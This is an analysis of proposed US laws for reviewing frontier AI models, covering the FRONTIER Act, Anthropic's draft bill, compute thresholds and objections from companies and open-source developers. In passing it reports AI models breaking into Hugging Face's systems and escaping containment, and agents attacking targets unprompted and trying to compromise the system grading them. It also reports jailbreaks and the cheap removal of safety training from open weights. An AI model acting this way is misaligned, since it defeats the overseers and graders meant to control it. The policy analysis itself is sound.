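Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, began with a much bigger proposal. Their Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, was 269 pages long and also covered the workforce, cybersecurity and research. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the House Democratic Commission on AI came out against it within hours. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that the draft would have established CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, in law and authorised $100 million a year for it.

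In July the two turned one part of the draft into a bill, as the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* explains. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would not require a government test before release. Every developer of a model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations would have to publish a report on the model's risks by the day of release. Developers that had spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and taken in more than $50 million would also have to publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit. Those with at least $10 billion in AI spending and more than $5 billion in revenue over the same period would have to hire a private evaluator licensed by the Commerce Department.

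The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, points out that the auditor checks whether a company has kept to its own framework, while the licensed evaluator judges whether the company's safety practices are good enough.

The bill defines "good enough", which is unusual. A model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. If an evaluator thinks a model has a 1 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, the expected loss is $10 billion, so the model would be acceptable if its expected benefits were $11 billion. The test does not depend on who gets the benefits and who suffers the disaster, which was the main concern in the argument about imposing risks on strangers.

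An evaluator's negative opinion wouldn't stop a release. The evaluator would report at least every six months, and the developer would have to describe how it planned to respond. A developer could release a model and replace it between two reports.

The commerce secretary could issue an emergency order suspending a model's development, release or internal use. The secretary would first have to find a present or impending risk that the model would materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The incident would have to involve the model helping with a weapon, committing a crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control.

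A provisional order could last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only after a new finding. A company that broke an order would face a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and a person who broke one wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

The FRONTIER Act would give companies a much better procedure than the one Anthropic faced in June. Before issuing an order, the secretary would have to notify the company and give it a chance to fix the problem and argue its case, unless the danger was too imminent to wait. The company would get the basis for the order and the conditions for lifting it in writing, and congressional committees would get a copy within three days. The company could then ask for a hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order. But Commerce would have up to 30 days to hold the hearing and decide, and courts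 could review the provisional order only on constitutional grounds until Commerce issued a final one. Commerce lifted the June controls after 18 days, so a similar episode under the Act could end before the hearing took place.

The bill would also make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An official could still try to cite some other reason. Lutnick's letter in June cited the risk that foreign military intelligence would obtain the models, and a court might have to decide whether that counts as a different reason.

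*Congress moves at tech pace* criticises the gap between what developers would have to report and what the government could act on. Developers would have 72 hours to report any loss of control over a frontier model, even if it did no harm, but the government could act only on a very large risk. The gap is defensible because a harmless escape can be a sign of something worse, and reports of earlier escapes would help officials judge later ones. It would be harder to defend if the reports kept coming and nobody could require developers to fix the problem.

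The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would give the Department of Homeland Security a similar power. The department could order companies to slow or shut down dangerous models, and companies would have to build the technical means to obey (Office of Rep. Lieu, *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms*, 2026).

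### Anthropic's own draft

In October Politico revealed that Anthropic had been showing lawmakers its own bill. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would examine the developers and their models, and would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result.

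Anthropic's draft sets almost the same harm threshold as the FRONTIER Act, but the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model, and no other agency could suspend one. Under the FRONTIER Act, the department could issue the order itself, usually after hearing the company, and a court could review the order only afterwards.

Anthropic has an obvious reason to want this proposal, since a letter from Lutnick took its best-known product off the market in a day. The proposal may still be right for a hosted service, but it is a poor fit for an open-weight release planned for tomorrow. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which seems fair.

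Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that no incident the leading labs have disclosed has caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. The power could still have been useful, because the test concerns future risk rather than past damage. But a judge would probably want to know why a model that had done little harm was about to do a great deal.

### Permission first

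Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, would require AI companies to have a public charter to operate, much as national banks do. She published her proposal, the National AI Charter Act, as a framework on October 1 and has not yet introduced it as a bill. A new federal authority would charter companies worth less than $1 billion, and larger ones would need the approval of Congress. All of them would have to renew their charters every ten years. Companies would also have to prove that high-risk systems are safe in isolated government facilities and win federal approval before releasing them.

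Congress is the most accountable body available, but it is badly suited to chartering AI companies. Every big developer would have to win a vote in both chambers, which would give each a strong reason to spend money on elections, and a company that had offended the majority could lose its right to exist. The charter would also come with conditions unrelated to dangerous models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) lists union and public-interest seats on boards and a ban on owning both AI systems and the infrastructure they run on. Google, which owns both, would presumably have to split up. The framework doesn't define "AI company".

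Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would forbid the release of superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a federal agency exists to protect the public. According to Crowell & Moring, the bill's criteria for superintelligence include the ability to speed up AI research, to get into secured systems without authorisation, and to keep running when a human tries to shut it down. OpenAI's models already showed the second of these abilities when they broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, so the bill's reach depends heavily on whether a model must meet every criterion or only some of them.

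The pause would probably matter more than the ban at first, because it would apply immediately. It might even give a president who dislikes regulation a reason to set up the new agency quickly, since the pause would hold up American developers until the agency opened.

In September, Reuters reported that John Thune, the Republican Senate majority leader, was negotiating a bill with Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the bill would require developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. It would also let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, though a company could challenge the decision in federal court. It was surprising that the Republican leadership was discussing this power,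 because Trump's June order had disclaimed it. The negotiators had published no text and still disagreed about who should run the tests.

| Proposal | What it covers | Reviewer | Deadline | Standard | Power to stop a release | If officials are late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal | Models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Energy Department | None | No pass mark | Only if the company doesn't cooperate | Release probably goes ahead |
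| Gottheimer–Lawler | Models covered by Commerce rules | NSA | 30 days, plus 30 | NSA's recommendations | Yes, until the company follows them | Release goes ahead |
| FRONTIER Act | Models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Licensed private evaluators, for the largest developers | A report every six months | Benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | Commerce order, for imminent catastrophic risk | Release goes ahead |
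| Anthropic's draft | The largest developers | Registered private evaluators | 72 hours to report an imminent danger | Imminent risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage | Judge's order, at Commerce's request | Release goes ahead |
| Jayapal's framework | High-risk systems | New charter authority | Not specified | Company proves safety | Yes | Release waits |
| Sanders–Casar | Superintelligence and advanced AI | New agency | Not specified | Ban on superintelligence | Yes | Pause continues |
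| Senate negotiators' draft | The most capable models | Undecided | Undecided | Duty to prevent catastrophic risks | Yes, with a court challenge | Undecided |

### One model under each proposal

Suppose an American company worth $20 billion, with $1 billion a year in AI revenue, trains a model with 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The model is excellent at breaking into computer networks. In March the company starts selling access to it as a hosted service, and in September it publishes the weights. The company has never trained anything larger.

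S. 2938 would not apply in either month, because the model used only 60 percent of the compute that brings a developer into the programme. The FRONTIER Act would not apply either, because the risk report, the evaluator and even the emergency order all require a model above 10<sup>26</sup> operations. If the commerce secretary thought the model was about to cause a disaster, the department would have to rely on its other powers, such as the export controls it used in June. The clause that makes emergency orders the only route protects only models above the threshold, so it wouldn't prevent another action like the June letter.

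The FRONTIER Act does count later training by the developer. If the company used more than 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> further operations to improve the model over the summer, the total would pass 10<sup>26</sup> and the September release would be covered. The bill names the release of weights as an example of a substantial modification, so the company would then have to publish a new risk report, but it could do so on the same day it released the weights. An emergency order would by then come too late, because it would bind the company and anyone knowingly acting in concert with it, but not a stranger who had already downloaded a copy.

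Under the Gottheimer–Lawler bill, if the Commerce rules covered the model, the hosted service's release in March would be delayed by up to 60 days while the NSA tested it. The agency might recommend a filter that blocks requests for help with attacks, but once the weights were published in September, anyone who downloaded them could run the model without the filter. The NSA would review the model again only if publishing the weights of an otherwise unchanged model counted as a substantial modification, and Congress should make sure it does. The rule about missed deadlines also works much better for the hosted service than for the weights, because nobody could recall the weights after publication.

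Anthropic's draft would probably cover this company. According to Baker Botts, the June framework behind the draft applied to developers of very large models with yearly AI revenue above $500 million or an AI research budget above $1 billion. Anthropic has also recommended a compute threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> for large developers. The company would have to test the model and publish a report on it. In March, Commerce could ask a judge to halt the service if it could show an imminent danger on the required scale. In September, Commerce would need the order before the upload.

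Jayapal's framework would stop the company much earlier, by requiring it to get a charter from Congress before doing any of this. If the authority classed the model as high-risk, the hosted service would also need federal approval. Releasing open weights would probably be impossible, since companies would have to keep an emergency shutdown that federal inspectors could trigger, and no such shutdown works on copies that other people hold. The AI Kill Switch Act would raise the same difficulty for any open-weight model it covered.

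Under the Sanders–Casar bill, the company might not be able to finish training until the new agency existed. The Senate negotiators' draft would apply to models based on their capability, so it could well cover a model this good at hacking, although Reuters named only Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as American companies with models in that class.

Trump's executive order has the best trigger for this model because its classified benchmark measures hacking skill rather than compute. But the company could decline to take part.

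### Why 10<sup>26</sup> operations is a poor trigger

The example is plausible. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including some that advanced the frontier. The figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from its successes and failures at tasks, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong. One participant, Vladimir Nesov, pointed out that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may still have used more.

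It is unclear whether the FRONTIER Act's limits on presidential power would have applied to Fable 5, because that depends on a number Anthropic has not published.

On the same day, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> alone could miss capable models and had left the Hugging Face break-in outside regulation. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (ITHome) reports that Anthropic has been recommending a threshold ten times lower for large developers since June. McCandlish expected this to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

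Compute became the usual trigger because bigger training runs tended to produce more capable models. But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. Suppose the amount needed halves every year. If training a model takes 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 2026, training an equally capable one would take 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> in 2027. The 2027 model would be just as good at hacking, but S. 2938 and the FRONTIER Act would not cover it. To keep covering models with the same ability, Congress would have to halve the threshold every year.

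Neither bill makes the threshold easy to lower. The FRONTIER Act lets officials raise it but not lower it, even though the bill directs them to take account of advances in efficiency. Its drafters may have been thinking instead of harmless models that would cross the threshold as computing gets cheaper. S. 2938 allows a new definition only if Congress passes a joint resolution approving it.

A threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> would cover the model in the example. By ChinaTalk's estimate, it would also cover the largest Chinese models, though an American agency would have trouble making their developers cooperate. But the benefit would be temporary. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, the gain from a tenfold cut in the threshold would be gone in a little over three years.

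Other measures of training have similar problems. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before it goes through reinforcement learning. According to IT之家's account of Kaplan's post, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model (0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower score on Anthropic's index of capability (137 against 149), so a limit on loss would have caught the weaker model first.

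A law could instead use tests of what a model can do, but somebody would have to run them before anyone knew whether the law applied. A sensible law would use both compute and testing. Companies above a certain size whose models exceed a low compute threshold would have to notify the government and hand over test results, which would determine which models get a full review. Mistakes in the first step would do fairly little harm, because a notice doesn't delay a release. Compute suits that step well because a developer can estimate it before training begins.

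### The state laws

States have moved faster than Congress, but the leading state laws rely on disclosure rather than approval. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety policies, disclose their risk assessments, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers (The Decoder, *Anthropic supports California's AI law*). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), from the Carnegie Endowment, describes this approach as trusting companies to design their own precautions while giving officials ways to check their claims. New York's RAISE Act is similar but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. An Illinois bill goes further by requiring yearly independent audits, which Mondaq's *AI* (2026) calls the first such state requirement. The FRONTIER Act would displace much of this state regulation, and its sponsors' *Section-by-Section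 Summary* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) names all three laws as targets.

### What the new Congress might pass

Every bill that hasn't become law lapses when the new Congress opens in January 2027. Sponsors can reintroduce their bills, but the committees have to start over. The FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists it as still pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Thune will lose control of the Senate floor, and Cruz will lose control of the Commerce Committee.

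The incoming Democrats have made many promises, not all of them compatible. Crowell & Moring list several of the plans. Lieu intends to push the AI Kill Switch Act. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, who may chair the Intelligence Committee, wants NIST, CAISI's parent agency, to lead a process for testing and verifying models. Representative Ro Khanna of California plans a bill that would ban models that can improve themselves until a series of federal safeguards is in place. Scott Wiener, who wrote several of California's AI laws and is about to enter the House, proposes independently verified safety standards with fines for breaking them. Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed of Michigan wants an independent safety agency and a ban on superintelligence.

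Gottheimer has a more modest goal of one good bill that can pass both chambers. "We're not going to be able to boil the ocean on day one," he said in November.

The seat counts in Congress favour Trump. Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, so they can pass bills in the House without Republican votes but will usually need four Republican senators to end debate. To override a Trump veto, they would need two-thirds of both chambers, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. They would therefore need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. A bill like the FRONTIER Act or the Gottheimer–Lawler proposal might conceivably win that many Republican votes, but Jayapal's charters and the Sanders–Casar pause almost certainly would not.

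## Objections from AI companies and their allies

AI companies and their investors will try to influence whatever Congress takes up in January, but they don't all want the same thing.

Anthropic goes furthest towards accepting a government power to approve releases. In 2025 it supported only laws that made developers disclose their safety practices. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares frontier models to aircraft in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* and proposes that the government be able to block or reverse a release. He would limit this power to four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. He also wants protections against political favouritism. The draft bill Anthropic later showed lawmakers would require a judge's order.

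OpenAI has changed its position twice. In 2023, it wrote that decisions about deploying the most powerful systems "must have strong public oversight". Two years later, Sam Altman told a Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". By September 2026, the company was asking Congress for compulsory rules. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane (2026), proposed common tests, independent assessments and incident reports for the few laboratories that build the most capable models. He wanted governments to agree on when development should slow or stop, but he didn't propose an agency that could refuse a release.

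Meta has been more hostile to outside rules. In July 2025, citing legal uncertainty, it refused to sign the European Union's Code of Practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed. Mark Zuckerberg later lobbied against Trump's draft order. In September 2026 he signed the White House accord and called it a starting point for industry-wide standards, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign.

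Political spending in the AI industry doesn't always match companies' public statements. OpenAI now supports New York's RAISE Act, but its president, Greg Brockman, is a major donor to Leading the Future, which campaigned against the state legislator who sponsored that law. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode liked some of OpenAI's ideas on audits and incident reporting but pointed to this lobbying (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic has given $20 million to a group that backs candidates who favour AI rules.

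| Company or group | What it accepts | What it opposes or leaves out | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Compulsory testing; a power to block releases over four dangers | Blocking without a fair process and technical evidence | Sells itself as the careful developer, and rules would bind its rivals |
| OpenAI | Compulsory assessments and incident reports | Official control of customer access as a long-term practice; no request for approval power | Caution costs less if rivals must match it |
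| Google | Early access for CAISI; outside audits under the accord | Making developers answer for uses they cannot see | Sells models to the customers who would answer instead |
| Microsoft | Early access for CAISI | Did not sign the accord | Sells its own and other firms' models through its cloud service |
| Meta | Outside audits under the accord | The EU Code; the May draft order | Wants new models quickly for its social media and advertising business |
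| Nvidia | Outside audits under the accord | Separate rules in each state | Sells chips to most developers, so slower training could reduce sales |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Laws against harmful uses | Rules on how companies develop models | Owns stakes in AI start-ups |
| Business Software Alliance | Voluntary early access, in phases | Praised the June order for being voluntary | Its members build products that depend on frontier models |

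### Whether officials know enough

One of the main objections to regulation is that officials lack the knowledge to make good decisions. Amodei states this objection fairly, although he wants more regulation. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that the knowledge needed for good economic decisions is scattered among many people, so a central authority can't gather it. An official deciding whether to block a model would have to know what it can do, how well its safeguards work, and what the public would lose by waiting. But the developer knows the most about the model and its safeguards, and the benefits depend on millions of users who haven't tried it yet.

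Amodei proposes narrowing the gap between companies and officials with embedded evaluators, independent experts who work inside a company with roughly an employee's access. Some evidence suggests this access helps. Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, review internal data and interview staff. METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Testers could hardly have learned this from a finished model alone.

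Officials also know things that companies don't, such as intelligence about foreign hackers' targets. Nobody, including the developer, can predict all the benefits of a new model. Hayek's point is therefore a good reason to limit officials to reviewing a few dangers they can investigate, and to keep them from deciding whether a model is good for the economy.

### Whether a test can show that a model is safe

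Users can ask a general-purpose model almost anything, and testers can try only some of those requests. If testers make 10,000 attempts to get dangerous help and all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at 95 percent confidence. At that rate, about 300 of a million similar attempts after release might succeed. Real attackers would do better, because they would look for methods the testers hadn't thought of.

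A review doesn't have to certify that a model is harmless, so this objection is not decisive. Drug regulators approve medicines that injure some patients, and aviation regulators approve planes that might crash. In TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* (2026), Trevor Horwitz, the security chief of the compliance firm TrustNet, calls computer security "risk management, not risk elimination." A reviewer can reasonably conclude that a model gives little new help to attackers, or that its safeguards would make an attack slow and expensive.

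The objection is stronger against laws that would require a company to prove a system safe, as Pramila Jayapal's framework would for high-risk systems. Official approval could also mislead customers. Lisa Falzone, president of the security company Athena Security, told TechTarget that a federal review could become a "meaningful trust signal" for business buyers. A hospital might take that to mean a model was safe for medical advice, even if testers had looked only at hacking. An agency could reduce this problem by publishing a short list of what it had and had not tested.

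### The standard applied to Fable 5

When the Commerce Department forced Fable 5 offline in June, Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments for all frontier model providers".

The claim depends on the difference between universal and narrow jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around a model's safeguards. A universal jailbreak gets a model to give many kinds of forbidden help, while a narrow one works only in particular circumstances. Testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic thought every safeguard in the industry was vulnerable to narrow ones. It had tried to make universal jailbreaks hard to find, and it kept customer data for 30 days to detect and stop attacks.

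Suppose officials recall any model in which somebody finds a narrow jailbreak within a month, and fifty research teams each have an independent 5 percent chance of finding one. The chance that they all fail is 0.95<sup>50</sup>, or about 8 percent, so officials would recall about 92 percent of new models. If this was the standard, Anthropic was roughly right about its effect.

But officials may not have used this standard, since they thought the workaround was much more serious than Anthropic did. They also lifted the controls without demanding a perfect safeguard, and developers then kept releasing models. Google alone released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

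A better standard would be how much a model adds to what an attacker can already do. If other public models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, as Anthropic argued, taking Fable 5 offline did little to stop anyone from finding them.

Comparing each model with a rival's latest one can let danger build up over many releases. If every new model is only 10 percent more dangerous than the last, each looks acceptable, but after ten releases the danger is about 2.6 times as great as at the start. The earlier models may also have been too dangerous to release. Reviewers should therefore compare new models with a fixed baseline, and change it only when defences have improved.

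Anthropic's claim is a much stronger objection to a badly specified or missing standard than to review itself. The company seems to agree, since the same statement supported letting the government block unsafe models through a statutory process that was transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts". Anthropic had an obvious financial interest in getting Fable 5 back, and the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, pointedly mentioned its "pre-IPO valuation" that evening. But The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026) notes that the company had called for a blocking power two days before the order, so it did not invent the position to get out of trouble.

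### Vague rules and investment

Investors pay for a model long before anyone knows how reviewers will judge it. Suppose a developer spends $1.5 billion on a model that will earn $200 million a month for ten months, until a better one replaces it. Without a review, the developer makes a profit of $500 million. A one-month review cuts the profit to $300 million, and a three-month review turns it into a loss of $100 million. A company can plan for a review that always takes a month, perhaps by starting it before the model is finished. But investors who can't tell whether a review will take one month or three may not fund the model at all.

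This is a good objection to open-ended delay, but the unpublished voluntary framework is also vague. Horwitz and Tyler Saltsman, who runs the AI firm EdgeRunner, both told TechTarget that customers could come to expect a voluntary review. Companies could plan more easily for a law with a published threshold and a firm deadline than for an informal expectation of that kind. Some uncertainty would remain, because officials would need some discretion to deal with dangers that Congress had not foreseen.

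Investors have so far tolerated a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic went public on November 19, five months after a government letter had taken its best-known product offline, and raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. Its shares rose 15.9 percent on November 30, when Amodei called for binding rules and announced a delay in training. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is little evidence of how investors viewed his essay. A famous company's share price also doesn't show that a small developer could raise money under the same conditions.

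### Regulating uses instead of models

Andreessen Horowitz and other investors argue that lawmakers should regulate what people do with AI and leave the models alone:

1. The same ability can serve good and bad purposes. A model that finds software flaws helps both the engineer who repairs them and the thief who exploits them.
2. Harm occurs only when a person puts the ability to a bad use.
3. The law can punish those uses, and it already forbids most of them.
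4. So the law should punish harmful uses and not restrict the models.

Google made a narrower version of the argument in March 2025, when it told the White House that developers often cannot see how their customers use a model and that the customers may be better placed to manage the risks. Wang, who works for a private company, finds that official guidance in the United States, Singapore and Japan already places much of the responsibility on organisations that use AI. This approach works well for loans, hiring and medical care. If a bank's AI system illegally turns down borrowers, regulators can find the bank and fine it. A test before release would probably not have revealed what the bank would do.

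The argument is weaker for the dangers that review is supposed to catch. A ransomware gang in a country that doesn't extradite criminals has little to fear from an American prosecutor. In June, Trump ordered the Justice Department to prioritize crimes committed with AI, which is sensible, but prosecutors usually act after the damage is done.

The second premise is also false for some incidents. No customer told OpenAI's models to break into Hugging Face in July. In *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*, Singh (2026) reports that Amodei described agents that attacked targets without being told to and tried to compromise the system grading them. A law about uses could cover such a case only by treating the developer's own test as a use, which would mean regulating how companies develop models.

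Governments punish bombers and also control who can buy explosives, because they don't expect the threat of prison to stop every bomber. They don't restrict who can buy most household chemicals. AI law could work the same way, regulating how models are used for most purposes and reviewing them before release for a few abilities that could do exceptional damage.

### Lawsuits, audits and published plans

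Companies that dislike government approval power often suggest that they keep the release decision but publish a safety plan, pay outsiders to check that they follow it, and compensate anyone they harm.

Lawsuits alone are too weak when victims can't identify the model or the company can't pay, but they are useful alongside other rules. Amodei wants companies to remain liable even when they have met every new safety requirement, according to the Greek site InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Otherwise, a company might use a successful review as a defence in court and take less care after passing it.

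Audits have an advantage over a single test before release. An auditor can examine training and internal use, and might have noticed weak containment before OpenAI's models escaped in July. Auditors can also adapt faster than a statute. In a passage that Lockwood quotes, Amodei warned in January 2026 that rigid rules could become "safety theater", with companies wasting time on tests that don't make anyone safer. OpenAI has endorsed two California bills, one to designate qualified assessors and one to set independence standards for AI auditors. Lehane acknowledged that OpenAI had declined to endorse some of the bills it now supports, and said the company changed its position because of the recent jump in its models' capabilities.

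Unless the law forbids it, a company can release a model even after an auditor's damning report. Financial audits have force because American law requires companies that sell shares to the public to file audited accounts. Congress could give AI audits similar force by forbidding a release without a favourable opinion, but private auditors would then hold the approval power that many companies object to. Amodei's proposal addresses this by letting either a government agency or government-authorised private evaluators do the testing, while the government keeps the power to act on the results.

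Published plans are weaker still, because the company that wrote one can usually change it. Such voluntary promises also have a mixed history. In 2023 the Biden administration obtained safety commitments, including outside testing before release, from seven leading AI companies in July and eight more in September (White House, 2023). Three years later, Trump was asking several of the same companies to promise outside checks again. Basu summed up the terms of Trump's accord as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

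### Limits that companies would set for themselves

On September 12, 2026, Amodei called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, had already signed a petition asking the US government to help slow development, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development*. He proposed that companies admit embedded evaluators, that democratic governments and industry coordinate the pace of development, and that the United States seek international cooperation, including with China. Altman agreed and promised to admit evaluators too, and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right."

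Altman's promise is some evidence for the "Race to the Top" that Amodei describes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Amodei argues that a company that adopts a responsible practice attracts talented recruits, and rivals copy the practice to compete for them. This probably works for practices that cost little. Slowing down is harder to copy, because a company that waits may lose customers to one that doesn't.

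Suppose two developers would each gain 3 if both were careful and 2 if both raced. If only one raced, it would gain 4 and the other would gain 1. Whatever the other does, each gains more by racing, so both race and end up with 2, although both would prefer 3. A promise to be careful doesn't change this unless each developer can check what the other is doing and has something to lose by breaking the promise.

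On November 30, Anthropic and OpenAI both proposed solutions. Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, and that it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on more capable ones. He wants Congress to require everyone to wait 60 to 90 days, and to let the government block training or deployment when a model's abilities exceed what its safeguards can handle.

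Altman and Brockman suggested common limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Companies could raise the limits as safety techniques improved, but would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that the first threshold would focus on whether developers can still monitor what their models are doing. OpenAI had paused its most capable training in September and complained that it lost ground to competitors as a result, a disadvantage that common limits would spare it.

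OpenAI would base the limits partly on perplexity, which is another way to express pretraining loss. If a model assigns probabilities p<sub>1</sub> to p<sub>N</sub> to the correct next words, its perplexity is exp(−(1/N) Σ ln p<sub>i</sub>). A perplexity of 10 means the model is on average as uncertain as someone choosing among ten equally likely words, and a lower number is better. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki accepts that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that outsiders can't verify OpenAI's figures, because they come from its internal code.

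Anthropic's delay is just as hard to check. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside the company saw the original November date, and that Anthropic decides when its safety work is good enough to resume. Anthropic also decides which research counts as safety work and is therefore exempt from the 14-day wait. Still, the delay is probably real, because Anthropic told investors in its October share prospectus about a delay of more than a month. A false statement there would carry legal risk, which makes the company's promise more believable.

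An agreement among competitors to hold back better models might also break American antitrust law, even if its purpose were safety, because the law restricts rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce. Congress could solve this by setting the limits itself or by authorising the companies to agree on them under supervision.

The companies' proposed limits need public review and can't replace it. OpenAI left open in its post who would enforce the limits and what governments would do, but it said society should decide how far AI may surpass people, and six companies can't make that decision for society. Lehane had written in September that industry standards should "complement—not replace" compulsory rules, and Amodei argues that a single company abandoning its voluntary commitments could put the public at risk. Still, the companies could start before Congress acts, and their limits would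 cover training and internal use, which a review just before release would miss.

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, thinks the regulator is the weak point in Amodei's plan. He complains that Amodei's long discussion of controlling AI never addresses how to control the officials who could shut it down, and he says large firms would end up writing the rules. Le Pogam's business gives him his own reasons to dislike regulation, and he overlooks Amodei's request in June for protections against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. But Amodei gave that request only half a sentence, and the June order against Anthropic showed why the protections need more attention.

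## Objections from open-source developers

Open-source developers share Le Pogam's fear that large firms would write the rules. Also, a review that only delays a hosted service could make some of their open-weight releases impossible.

In July 2026, US officials were reportedly considering limits on Chinese open-weight models, and much of the industry defended open weights in general. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated July 24, had more than 270 signatories by August 3, including Hugging Face, the Linux Foundation, Mozilla and the research group EleutherAI. Google and OpenAI, which mostly sell closed models, also signed, but Anthropic did not. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) thought the signatories had reason to worry after what the government had done to Fable 5.

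The letter opposes a ban on open weights and warns against "premature restrictions", but it doesn't discuss a government test before release. Some of the signatories would probably accept such a test. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) accepts that AI needs rigorous testing, strong safeguards and clear governance. How much review threatens open-source developers depends mostly on what a model has to do to pass.

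### Why open weights are harder to review

A reviewer who approves a hosted service can rely on the developer's filters, monitoring and power to withdraw the model, but published weights come with none of these protections.

Removing a model's built-in safeguards is also cheap. In *BadLlama* (2023), Pranav Gade and colleagues removed the safety training from one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200 and kept its general abilities. A reviewer therefore learns little from testing an open-weight model as its developer set it up. The reviewer has to judge every later version in a single decision, based on the most dangerous one that somebody else could make.

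*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI retrained its gpt-oss models to be as good as possible at biology and hacking before it published their weights in 2025. The retrained model was still weaker than o3, a closed model that OpenAI already sold, and added at most a little to what other open models could do in biology. A government could run the same kind of test. But somebody may find a better way to retrain the model two years later, so the test can only establish a minimum for how dangerous the model is.

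A company whose hosted service fails a review can add a filter and try again. An open-weight developer has fewer options, because anyone who downloads the model can remove the filter. The developer could leave dangerous material out of the training data or wait until the world has better defences. Leaving material out may make the model worse at legitimate biology. If reviewers insist that a model be safe in anyone's hands, a very capable open-weight model may never pass, and the approval requirement would then ban its release. The U.S. Senate bill S. 2938 counts an open-source release as deployment but avoids this problem because it has no pass mark.

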